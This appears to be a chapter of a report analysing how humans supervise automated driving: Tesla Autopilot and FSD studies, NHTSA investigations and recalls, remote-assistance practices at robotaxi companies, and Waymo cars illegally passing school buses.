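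Four drivers lost track of whether Autopilot was on. One of them, testing whether the car would take an exit, switched off the automatic steering with a slight touch of the wheel and did not notice, so for a moment nobody was steering. When the car failed to take the exit, the driver took hold of the wheel and told the researchers, "don't worry, I had a handle on it".

Banks and colleagues reported 21.75 minutes of hands-off driving in about eight hours. That is exactly 20 periods of 60 seconds plus seven of 15 seconds, so the total seems to include only stretches long enough to trigger a warning, and the real figure was probably higher. The drivers also had a safety driver beside them and were periodically asked to switch between manual and automated driving, both of which probably made them more alert than they would have been alone.

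The study concludes that designers have given drivers an impossible task. It recommends either leaving drivers in charge of steering or speed, or removing them from driving altogether. Twelve short drives without eye tracking cannot support such a broad conclusion. The drives are better evidence against the design tested, which let people drive hands-free for a minute before it reacted and then gave them a message they could easily miss.

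### A month with the same car

Habits take longer than 40 minutes to form. IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent drivers cars for a month and filmed them driving. Half the cars had only adaptive cruise control, and the other half also had lane centring.

At first the drivers behaved much as they would have in an ordinary car, according to Streetsblog USA (2020). As the weeks passed, they looked away, checked their phones and took their hands off the wheel more often. Those with lane centring were about 12 times as likely to take both hands off as people driving manually. Nobody crashed, so the effect of this change in behaviour on safety is unknown. The drivers knew about the cameras, which may have made them behave better than usual.

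In a later IIHS study, 14 people used Autopilot for about a month. They learned to respond to the reminders sooner, so fewer reminders escalated. The researchers were not convinced that this made the drivers more attentive. A driver who has learned the timing of the reminders can nudge the steering wheel to stop them without watching the road.

### NHTSA's Autopilot investigation

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in 2021 after Teslas using it hit emergency vehicles. It reviewed 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the agency set aside 489 of them, for instance because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was off. (These 489 also include 75 crashes involving a test version of Full Self-Driving.) The remaining 467 fell into three groups:

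| Type of crash | Number |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver had time to respond to | 211 |
| The car left a slippery road | 145 |
| The driver switched off the steering without meaning to, and the car left the road | 111 |

Fourteen people died in 13 of the 211 frontal crashes. NHTSA could estimate how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of the 211. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that it was visible for at least five seconds in 59 cases, and for more than ten seconds in 19 of those. A driver with the average takeover time of 2.7 seconds can stop from 65 mph on a dry road within the distance the car would cover at that speed in just under five seconds, so most of these crashes were probably avoidable.

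Few drivers tried to avoid crashing. In 82 percent of the 135 crashes with usable data, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

However, unlike the drivers, NHTSA's investigators knew where to look when they watched each video. Some drivers may also have seen the hazard and expected the car to respond, as drivers did in Victor's test-track experiments. As with Avride, a count of crashes also leaves out the errors that drivers caught.

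In the 111 accidental switch-offs, drivers made the same mistake as Banks's driver at the motorway exit. If a driver turned the wheel hard enough, Autopilot stopped steering but kept controlling the speed, so the car still seemed to be driving itself. Of the 55 such crashes that NHTSA studied in detail, 43 happened less than five seconds after Autopilot stopped steering.

NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other companies' systems and called Tesla an industry outlier. Autopilot did much of the driving and was easy to switch on, but its checks on driver attention were weak. It resisted manual steering, while the other systems the agency tested let the driver steer and then resumed. NHTSA objected to the name "Autopilot" because it suggests that the driver is not in control, whereas competitors used words such as "assist".

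NHTSA's most damaging finding was that the drivers who crashed had satisfied Tesla's attention checks. Although these drivers were not watching the road, Tesla would find it harder to blame them than to blame a driver who had defeated the checks with a weight.

### The December 2023 recall

On December 12, 2023, Tesla recalled every US car with Autopilot, 2,031,220 in all. It accepted in its filing that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists five changes that Tesla made by software update:

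| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| Drivers did not realise that the steering was off | An optional setting in which overriding the steering also switches off the speed control, so the car slows noticeably |
| Drivers used Autopilot away from highways | Stricter attention checks near traffic controls such as lights |
| Drivers stopped paying attention as soon as Autopilot was on | Closer monitoring just after activation |
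| Drivers stopped paying attention later | A one-week suspension after three or five forced shutdowns, depending on whether the cabin camera is available |
| Alerts were easy to miss | Larger text, placed higher on the screen of the Model 3 and Model Y |

The first change addresses the accidental switch-offs well, but owners of cars already on the road had to turn it on in a menu, and NHTSA's testers could turn it on and off while driving. The second change still let drivers use Autopilot on roads with cross traffic. In July 2023, a Model Y using Autopilot on a rural Virginia highway had hit a tractor-trailer turning across its path, killing someone. Autopilot would not have been on if it worked only on roads without junctions.

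By January 2026 Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the cars, or 98.8 percent, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That is an excellent completion rate, but it doesn't measure how well the changes work.

NHTSA already doubted the recall's changes on April 25, 2024, when it closed its original inquiry and opened a new one, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024). Its test centre had covered the cabin camera in an updated car, and the warnings started as they had before the recall. The agency had also identified 20 crashes involving updated cars: nine frontal, six on slippery roads and five after an accidental switch-off.

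Twenty crashes in the four and a half months after the recall do not show that it failed. That is between four and five a month, compared with 18 a month in the year to August 2023, when NHTSA counted 216 crashes of the same three types. The improvement may be smaller than these figures suggest, because reports can arrive late. Tesla did not report one fatal crash from November 2023 until the following June, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). Some owners also installed the update later than others, so fewer updated cars were on the road to crash.

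To settle this, the agency asked Tesla for the miles driven with Autopilot each week, separately for cars with and without the update. With those miles and a complete count of crashes, it could compare crash rates. A complete count is harder to get, because Tesla's cars mostly send crash data only if an airbag or similar device has fired. NHTSA notes that airbags deploy in 18 percent of crashes reported to the police.

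### Does driver monitoring prevent crashes?

How much a driver-monitoring camera helps depends partly on how often drivers miss the car's errors while watching the road. Suppose drivers look away 30 percent of the time, and miss 80 percent of errors while looking away and 5 percent while watching. Overall, they would miss 27.5 percent. A camera that halved the time they look away would reduce this to about 16 percent, so they would miss roughly 40 percent fewer errors.

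But in Victor's experiments, 28 percent of drivers hit an obstacle they were looking at. If the example uses 28 percent instead of 5 percent, drivers miss about 44 percent of errors without the camera and 36 percent with it, so the camera prevents only 18 percent of the misses.

Crash data do not yet show whether monitoring drivers reduces crashes. In 2024 IIHS reported no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes, but that result covers the systems as a whole and does not isolate the effect of monitoring. Comparisons between brands are also unreliable, because buyers of cars with better monitoring may differ from other drivers.

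A carmaker could test whether stricter driver monitoring reduces crashes by sending it to a randomly chosen half of its cars first and to the rest a year later. If a fleet has 216 relevant crashes a year, each half should have about 108 without the change. A 30 percent reduction would leave about 76 in the half with stricter monitoring. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in only about one in 50 such trials. Nobody would lose existing protection, and the company has to stage the update anyway.

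### When the car does not notice that it cannot see

FSD does more of the driving than Autopilot and relies entirely on cameras to perceive the road. Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021 and in its place added software that is supposed to detect when glare, fog or dust has degraded the cameras' view and to alert the driver.

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of this software in October 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis on March 18, 2026. Land Line explains that an upgrade means the agency has found enough to suggest a defect may be real. An engineering analysis can lead to a recall or end with no defect found.

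NHTSA estimates that the analysis covers 3,203,754 cars. Tesla has only 1.75 million paying FSD customers worldwide, so the estimate probably includes many cars whose owners rarely or never use the system. The agency had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, and was examining six more. In the fatal one, the Tesla hit a pedestrian, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*.

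Safety in such conditions depends on the car detecting that its view is poor early enough for the driver to act, and on the driver then responding correctly. Suppose the alert comes in time in half of all cases and drivers respond correctly to 90 percent of timely alerts. The alert then prevents 45 percent of the crashes that would otherwise happen. Perfectly responsive drivers would raise this only to 50 percent, because in the other half of cases the alert would still come too late or not at all.

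A driver with the average takeover time needs about 460 feet to stop from 65 mph. If fog limits visibility to 300 feet, an alert that sounds when the car first detects a stopped truck comes too late. The car has to respond to the fog before any obstacle appears, either by slowing to about 48 mph or by getting the driver to do so.

A driver who is watching might notice the fog without an alert. But fog hides the truck from people as well as cameras, so both can miss it. With glare, a driver can lower the sun visor and may see well while the camera does not. In that case the driver has no reason to suspect a problem with the car.

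In the nine crashes, the car gave either no alert or one just before impact. NHTSA suspects that some of the drivers did not know the car was in trouble.

### Tesla's answers on visibility

Tesla began improving the detection software on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. According to Tesla's own analysis, the improved version might have affected three of the nine crashes.

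According to NHTSA, Tesla said in April 2025 that a technique it calls direct photon counting eliminates the camera's loss of performance in glare. If true, that would solve part of the problem, though it would not necessarily help in thick fog. In March 2026 the agency still did not know when Tesla had deployed its improved detection software or which cars had it. Tesla also told the agency that gaps in its data had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, so there may have been more than nine.

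On July 2, 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests, with answers due by August 12. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks how long each step takes, from when a condition such as fog comes into view until the car recognises it, alerts the driver and gives up control. These are the right figures to ask for, because the driver has only the time left after the earlier steps to take over.

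The agency also asks about an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to the limits of relying on cameras. The title alone does not show what Tesla's engineers concluded. Radar can detect a vehicle through fog or glare, so a car with radar depends less on identifying when its cameras are blinded.

Another request concerns the "FSD Degraded" alert. In 2024, Tesla changed it from red to yellow and removed its chime. Without the chime, drivers who are looking at the road are the most likely to miss the alert. Most of the Warwickshire drivers who overlooked a silent message responded once they heard a tone. Tesla may have made the changes to avoid annoying drivers with false alarms, which can lead people to ignore warnings altogether.

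Tesla has consistently said that FSD needs a fully attentive driver, including in a footnote on its website. NHTSA lists 15 public statements, most of which suggest otherwise. In one, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied to a driver who asked whether he could text while using a new version: "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". In another, he wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions". He also shared a video of a driver making espresso on the road.

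NHTSA has asked Tesla whether each statement is accurate and whether it overstates what the system can do. Tesla cannot easily rely on its footnote if its chief executive tells drivers they may sometimes text. Stricter camera monitoring would also do little good if Tesla relaxed its phone rules at the same time.

### Red lights and wrong lanes

NHTSA opened a second investigation, into traffic violations, on October 7, 2025. *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) covers an estimated 2,882,566 cars and 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In most of the incidents, cars ran red lights or entered lanes for oncoming traffic. Carrier Management reported that Tesla did not immediately comment but released an FSD update that week.

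According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), the agency had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports from Tesla and four media reports by December 3. In October it had counted 44 complaints. News of an investigation encourages people to complain, so the increase does not show that FSD was getting worse.

Tesla received extra time for some of its answers, partly because of the winter holidays. The request that covers monthly mileage has a new deadline of February 23 (NHTSA, 2026). The agency needs the mileage to calculate an incident rate.

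Some cars stopped properly at a red light and then drove into the intersection while it was still red. This error is especially hard to catch because the driver has just seen the car stop correctly and has little reason to keep a foot over the brake. A car pulling away at an ordinary 0.2 g covers about 23 feet in the average takeover time, far enough to reach crossing traffic.

NHTSA is therefore examining whether drivers had enough warning or time to intervene, as well as whether FSD broke the law. Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland. Tesla has since acted to correct the problem there, but the software may still mishandle similar intersections elsewhere.

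### How a jury divided the fault

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot in a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a T-junction at about 60 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides, who was standing beside it, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed. Tesla argued that he alone had caused the crash and that no car available at the time would have prevented it. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had oversold Autopilot and let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for.

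On August 1, 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67 percent of the fault to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

The jury's split of the fault is a reasonable compromise between misuse by the driver and abuse by the designer, in Parasuraman and Riley's terms. McGee chose to look for his phone while pressing the accelerator, but Tesla could foresee that some drivers would stop watching the road. The percentages are a jury's judgment about one crash, so they are little evidence of how much a better monitoring system would have improved safety. Punitive damages also make up more than four-fifths of Tesla's bill. A carmaker deciding how much to spend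 on monitoring therefore has more to fear from punitive damages than from its share of the fault.

### When the driver overrides the car

On June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left the road at high speed in Katy, Texas, crossed a yard and crashed through the wall of a house, killing Martha Avila, who was inside. According to TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026), the driver told sheriff's deputies that he had been using an automated driving system. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI software, replied publicly that the driver had pressed the accelerator and kept pressing it after the crash.

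In July, the NTSB supported Tesla on the main point, finding that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Law360 calls the system Autopilot, but Campbell (2026) identifies it as FSD in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*. NHTSA has also been investigating the crash.

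An override does not reveal what a driver intended. People sometimes press the accelerator when they mean to brake, and a driver who has not used the pedals for half an hour might be more likely to do so, though one crash cannot show that. Whatever the reason, a catch rate leaves out this kind of harm, because it counts only the errors that a driver corrects and not the ones a driver adds. A fuller formula is:

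dangerous errors per mile = system error rate × (1 − catch rate) + driver-added errors per mile

Suppose a system makes one dangerous error every 10,000 miles and drivers catch 80 percent of them, so one gets through every 50,000 miles. If drivers also make one dangerous intervention every 200,000 miles, they add a quarter to the number of errors that get through, but they still prevent far more errors than they cause. Now suppose the software becomes 100 times better and nothing else changes. Drivers then catch one error every 1.25 million miles and still cause one every 200,000 miles, so the car would be safer if they never intervened.

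No one has shown that today's supervised systems are near that point, and drivers must be able to overrule them. Carmakers can still make some overrides less dangerous. For example, a car could limit its acceleration if the driver floors the pedal while a wall is directly ahead. The limit would need exceptions, because a driver may have to accelerate hard to get off a railway crossing, and software that wrongly detects a wall on a clear road could prevent that.

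## Checking by remote staff

A driverless taxi has no supervising driver, so remote staff must correct its mistakes during a trip. They may be in another state or on another continent, and they usually help only after the car's software requests it.

Until 2026 the public knew little about this work. On February 3, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts sent 14 questions about it to seven US companies. At a Senate hearing the next day, Waymo's chief safety officer revealed that some of the company's remote staff work overseas, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026). All seven companies replied, though none answered every question.

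### From request to answer

Driving software requests help when it cannot interpret a scene with confidence, for example at an unusual road closure. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares the advice Aurora's staff give its driverless trucks to what a dispatcher tells a human driver. Waymo rejects a comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight from start to finish, because its agents handle one request and then move on to another car. As an extra precaution, Waymo's cars also send requests when they could continue without help. Tesla's passengers can also call for help.

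Companies differ in what the car does while it waits. Motional's cars have usually already stopped or slowed to a crawl. Waymo's software keeps making driving decisions and, according to Waymo's letter, resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent answers.

Waymo's system assigns each request to an available agent certified for that type of question. The agent sees the surroundings through the car's cameras and other sensors. Zoox's staff also see the software's planned actions, and Motional's cars send a proposed plan with the request.

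The agent then answers the question, approves the plan or suggests another path, such as two lane changes to get around a blocked pick-up area. At Waymo, an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average.

The software checks a remote agent's answer before acting on it. May Mobility's software can reject, adjust or delay a route that an agent suggests. In one of Waymo's videos, a car holds back from a suggested path because a cyclist is about to ride across it.

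This check works well when the car's sensors can show that the advice is wrong, for example by detecting a cyclist in the way. It works less well when the software needs help interpreting what the sensors detect. If the software cannot determine whether a bus's warning lights are on, it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer.

Sometimes a vehicle gets no answer from remote staff. Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe in that case, for instance by pulling off the freeway, and Waymo's cars look for a place to pull over if the connection fails. During the San Francisco power cut, however, the connection worked but the agents were slow to answer, so companies also need a rule for late answers.

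### Seven companies compared

The table combines the letters with follow-up answers from *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. The delay is the time data takes to travel one way between the car and the agent, and excludes the agent's thinking time.

| Company | Can staff drive the car? | Where they work | One-way delay (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given |
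| May Mobility | No | Michigan | 100–140, at worst 500 |
| Motional | No | Nevada | 300 to the agent, 80 back |
| Nuro | No | United States | 200 |
| Tesla | Yes, at up to 10 mph | Texas, California | Not given |
| Waymo | No, but they can prompt a stopped car forward at 2 mph | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 from US centres, 250 from abroad |
| Zoox | No | United States | At worst 333 |

Waymo argues that the route taken by data through the network matters more than physical distance, and notes that its two US centres have the same delay although they are more than 1,000 miles apart. The senator's office replies that Waymo's own figures undermine this, since the delay from abroad is two-thirds longer.

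The overseas connection adds a tenth of a second, which is small compared with the time an agent needs to look and answer. At 25 mph, a car travels less than 4 feet in a tenth of a second. If the agent takes five seconds, the car travels about 180 feet and a pedestrian can walk 20 feet. The car therefore has to check the road again before it acts on any answer, wherever the agent is.

Delay is more serious in remote driving than in remote assistance, because the driver steers using video that is already out of date. The senator's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It adds that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance.

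### Driving from a distance

Tesla is the only one of the seven companies whose staff can drive a car directly. In its letter, Tesla describes this as a last resort for moving a car out of a compromising position without waiting for someone to reach it. Staff can take over only when the car is stopped or nearly stopped, and the software limits them to 10 mph.

Waymo has a more restricted tool for a car that has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a high-speed road. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to move a short distance at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

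The higher speed is useful if a car has stopped on a railway crossing. At 10 mph it clears 60 feet in about four seconds, and at 2 mph it takes about 20. This matters especially for a Cybercab, which has no manual controls.

But a car can still cause harm at low speed. The Cruise taxi dragged a woman at no more than 7.7 mph, which is within Tesla's limit. A remote driver also may not be able to see someone underneath the car. Tesla checks the quality of the connection before it accepts commands, but gave the senator no figures for the delay.

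### Qualifications and working hours

About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and hold a Philippine driving licence. The other six companies require all their agents to hold a US licence, except for a few Motional employees who cannot get one because of a physical disability.

Waymo trains its overseas agents in the road rules of the places its cars serve. It also tests their English and colour vision, checks their driving records and recertifies them every six months. A US team handles collisions and other complex events.

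The senator's office objects that a foreign licence is no substitute for passing a US driving exam. The concern is reasonable for questions about traffic law, such as when to stop for a school bus, but a licence matters less for deciding whether an object in the road is a cardboard box. Waymo's separate test for each type of request could be a better safeguard than a general licence. Outsiders would need to know how often certified agents answer wrongly to judge whether it is.

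Working hours differ widely: Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, May Mobility's work less than eight hours with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, and Tesla's do about seven and a half hours of active work. Agents know to pay attention when a request arrives, so their job is easier in that respect than watching a road for rare hazards. Tired people still make mistakes, but none of the letters include error rates by hour of the shift.

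In 2025 Waymo had the certification company TÜV SÜD audit its remote assistance against the AVSC's industry guidance. The auditors spent several days at one of Waymo's centres and confirmed that the company followed the guidance. The audit is useful evidence about training and procedures, but the letter includes no measurement of how accurate the agents' answers were.

### What the companies withheld

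All seven companies declined to say how often staff help their cars. Waymo called the raw number of requests immaterial because its software resolves most of them by itself. This is a fair objection to counting requests, but Waymo also withheld the share of remote sessions that changed the car's plan, which Markey had asked for.

Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo has about 70 agents on duty for some 3,000 robotaxis, or about one agent for every 43 cars. Even with this few agents, the cars could be getting help often. If each request took 30 seconds, 70 agents could answer 8,400 requests an hour. Waymo's cars were driving about 4 million miles a week, or about 24,000 an hour, so the agents could answer about one request for every three miles driven. The true rate may be far lower.

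Motional said that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 percent now. Its cars have probably become better at getting around obstacles. But the total number of remote interactions may not have fallen, because other kinds of request may have become more common.

Markey also asked about every crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. Motional replied that it had none. Waymo and May Mobility treated the answer as confidential, and Tesla did not address the question in its letter.

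Markey has urged NHTSA to investigate and is preparing a bill on where agents work, their qualifications, the permitted delay and what companies must report. NHTSA intends to replace its 2017 guidance one chapter at a time, according to its *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment*. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) lists remote assistance among the new guidance's topics. Guidance would not bind the companies, so a reporting requirement would reveal more about how often agents make mistakes.

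### The school bus in Austin

One such mistake is public because cameras on a school bus recorded the car. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account.

At about 7:55 am on January 12, 2026, a westbound school bus stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and two stop arms were extended. The street had two lanes in each direction, an eastbound turning lane and no median, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. The weather was clear and the road was dry.

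A Waymo car with nobody inside approached from the opposite direction, in the left of the two eastbound through-lanes. It was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it.

The Waymo car sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Before the answer came, a fourth vehicle passed the bus in the right eastbound lane. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the stopped bus, and none crashed.

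Human drivers often break this law. School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* cites a survey that estimated about 39.3 million illegal passes in a year. The Waymo car did better than the four drivers who passed before it, until it acted on the agent's answer. The drivers' behaviour does not excuse the car's, because any vehicle that fails to wait endangers a child crossing the road.

The NTSB has not explained why the agent answered "No". The question covered both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on, so it is unclear from the answer which part the agent got wrong. The agent may have taken the passing traffic as a sign that the signals were off, but that is speculation.

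The senator's office asks whether the agent had a US licence and whether a slow connection had delayed the picture, but neither is a likely explanation. The agent was in Michigan, not the Philippines, and so probably had a US licence. The signals had presumably been on since before the car stopped, so a picture a fraction of a second old would still have shown them.

The office argues more persuasively that the event casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their software will ignore dangerous advice. Waymo promised in a letter written five weeks after the event that its cars will not follow unsafe paths. In Austin, the agent supplied a wrong fact, and the path may have been clear. A car can avoid a collision and still break a law meant to protect children who have not yet stepped into the road.

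### Whose answer should count

Suppose a car has stopped for a bus whose signals are on. Without remote help, its software would wrongly decide to drive on in 2 percent of such stops. Remote agents would give the wrong answer in 1 percent.

Under a deference rule, the car does whatever the agent advises, so it wrongly drives on in 1 percent of stops, half the car's own error rate. But if the two make their errors independently, the car's own judgment is right in 98 percent of the cases in which the agent is wrong, so the agent introduces nearly all the remaining mistakes.

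Under an agreement rule, the car moves only if the software and the agent both judge that it may move. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.02 percent of stops (0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002).

The price is more needless waiting. Suppose that at a parked bus with its signals off, the software wrongly decides to wait in 5 percent of cases and the agent in 3 percent. Under the agreement rule, either mistake is enough to keep the car standing:

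| Who decides | Drives past a bus with signals on | Waits at a bus with signals off |
|---|---|---|
| Car alone | 2% | 5% |
| Agent (deference) | 1% | 3% |
| Both must agree | 0.02% | 7.9% |

Compared with deference, the agreement rule prevents 98 illegal passes and causes 485 more needless waits in 10,000 stops of each kind, or about five waits for each pass it prevents. That trade-off is worthwhile for a school bus. During a power cut, however, hundreds of extra waits at a dark traffic signal could block ambulances. A company can use the agreement rule for school buses and deference for dark signals.

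Waymo says that its software decides whether to use an agent's advice, but has not published the rule it applied in Austin. A car following a deference rule would stop, receive a "No" and then drive on. It could also do this under an agreement rule if its software had wrongly concluded that the signals were off.

### When the car and the agent share an error

The 0.02 percent figure assumes that the agent and the software make errors independently, which is doubtful. The agent sees the scene through the car's cameras, so glare or a truck blocking the stop arm can mislead both. If the agent also sees the software's proposed plan, automation bias may lead them to approve it. Some scenes are hard for anyone to interpret, including the ones that cause the software to ask for help.

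If the agent is wrong 20 percent of the time when the software is wrong, instead of 1 percent, the joint error rate is 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.4 percent. That is 20 times the rate for independent errors but still less than half the rate under deference.

The agreement rule cannot let through more wrong moves than deference, however strongly the errors are linked, because a wrong move gets through only when the agent is wrong. In the worst case, the software is wrong whenever the agent is. The rate of wrong moves is then 1 percent under either rule, and the company gains nothing from the extra waiting.

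A company can make shared errors less likely by showing the agent the camera images before the software's conclusion, and by asking an open question such as "What are the bus's lights doing?" rather than a yes-or-no question. It could also ask a second agent the same question, although two people looking at the same blurred image may make the same mistake.

Waymo could also measure how often its agents are wrong when the software is also wrong. It already trains them on recordings of real events, and it could mix recordings with known answers into their ordinary work. By the 3/r rule, showing that the joint error rate is below 0.02 percent would take 15,000 stops without a joint error, which is feasible with recordings.

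### Mistakes that prompt no request

Remote staff can correct an error only if the car sends them a request. Suppose a car sends a request in time for 60 percent of its dangerous errors, and staff answer 99 percent of those requests correctly. Staff would then catch 59.4 percent of the dangerous errors. Perfect answers would raise that only to 60 percent, whereas software that detected uncertainty and sent a request in time for 80 percent of the errors would raise it to about 79 percent. Developers can make the software send requests more readily, but they then need enough staff to handle the additional requests.

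Waymo and Tesla describe remote staff who wait for requests rather than watch the cars continuously. Zoox's staff monitor its fleet but take part in a car's decisions only when it requests help. None of these companies justifies this arrangement by citing the limits of human attention, but the experiments on drivers who supervise automation provide good grounds for doing so.

A remote watcher would have even less to do than a test driver. At Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, someone who watched one car for 150 miles per shift would see an injury crash about once every 10,000 shifts, or once in more than 40 years of work. Errors that need correcting are more common than injury crashes, but probably much rarer than the hazards in Greenlee's simulator, where drivers' attention still faded within 40 minutes.

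A remote watcher would also react late. A car at 25 mph travels about 110 feet before an emergency command reaches it, assuming the average takeover time of 2.7 seconds and a delay of 150 milliseconds each way. Assigning one person to each car would require about 3,000 people on duty instead of 70. If each person watched ten cars, the company would need 300 people, but each would have less attention for any one car.

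Help on request is therefore better for most driving, but it should be combined with other ways of noticing errors. Staff could watch a car for the few minutes it takes to pass through a work zone, too short a time for their attention to fade much. A second program could compare the car's route with the road agency's list of closures and alert staff when they conflict, even if the driving software's confidence is high. This would help only if the list was up to date.

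Passengers can also notice what the software has missed, because they see the road directly. A Tesla passenger who sees cones ahead can speak to remote staff, though perhaps not in time to prevent a mistake. The Waymo car in Austin had no passenger to object when it started to move.

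## Finding and repairing faults in service

When neither the software nor a remote agent catches a driving error, the company can still keep its cars from repeating it. Staff first have to notice that separate errors form a pattern. They then decide whether to keep the cars out of situations where the error occurs while engineers look for the cause. The engineers write an update and test whether it corrects the error without creating new ones. After releasing the update, the company has to show that the error has become rarer on the road.

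Suppose a fleet illegally passes a stopped school bus once a month on average. Four or more passings in one month would happen by chance in only about one month in 50, so that many would be worth investigating. But a company that tracks 100 kinds of error in this way should expect about two false alarms a month, and needs enough staff to investigate them.

### What companies have to report

NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01 requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. Waymo told the agency about the Santa Monica collision the day it happened and filed the required report five days later, according to NHTSA.

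Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews 78 crashes that Waymo reported between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026, each serious enough to injure someone or set off an airbag. In 72 of them, another road user ran into the Waymo car, usually from behind. The reports can also show a Waymo car's mistakes in crashes where nobody hit it. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo car onto a freeway that it was not qualified to use, and it stopped in the right lane. About two minutes later, an SUV steering around it collided with a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below.

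During the same months, Waymo's cars were illegally passing school buses. They hit nobody, and companies generally do not have to report traffic violations that involve no crash, so the agency has to learn of them from the press, the police or the public, or by asking the company.

### From preliminary evaluation to recall query

NHTSA usually starts with a preliminary evaluation to find out how common a problem is. It can demand records and video from the company. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent to Waymo about school buses, warns of fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day for failing to answer. If the evidence suggests a defect, the agency can upgrade the inquiry to an engineering analysis, as it did with its inquiry into Tesla's cameras. A company can announce a recall at any stage.

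A software recall is a formal notice of a safety defect, and a company may file the notice after it has finished the repair. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* describes a fault that made Waymo's cars hit chains and gates. Waymo updated every affected car by late December 2024 but issued the recall months later. Federal law requires the notice once a manufacturer learns of a defect and decides "in good faith" that it affects safety, so the timing depends partly on when the company decides.

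If incidents continue after a recall, NHTSA can open a recall query to examine whether the remedy was adequate, as it did with Tesla's Autopilot update.

### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

On September 22, 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and children were getting off. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus and drove away along its other side. NHTSA learned of the incident from a media report and opened a preliminary evaluation on October 17. Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, the agency thought similar incidents had probably happened before.

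Atlanta's schools counted six cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses between May and November 11, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). After the Atlanta report, the Austin school district in Texas reviewed its bus camera footage. Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* quotes a district police official who said that none of the bus drivers had reported the problem.

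The footage showed 19 violations between August 19 and November 14, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. Austin ISD told Waymo in a letter that, in one violation, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

Austin's higher count may partly reflect its cameras. Koopman notes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that reports from Atlanta depended on somebody seeing the car. A city may therefore have no reports because nobody was looking for incidents.

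### Why the cars drove on

Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software has a rule against impeding priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. After a car stopped for a school bus, the software could classify the car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive it on to clear the path.

The rule was older than the fault, which appeared with a software release dated August 20, 2025. The release, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. This change to prediction caused an error in planning, which tests of the predictions alone could easily have missed.

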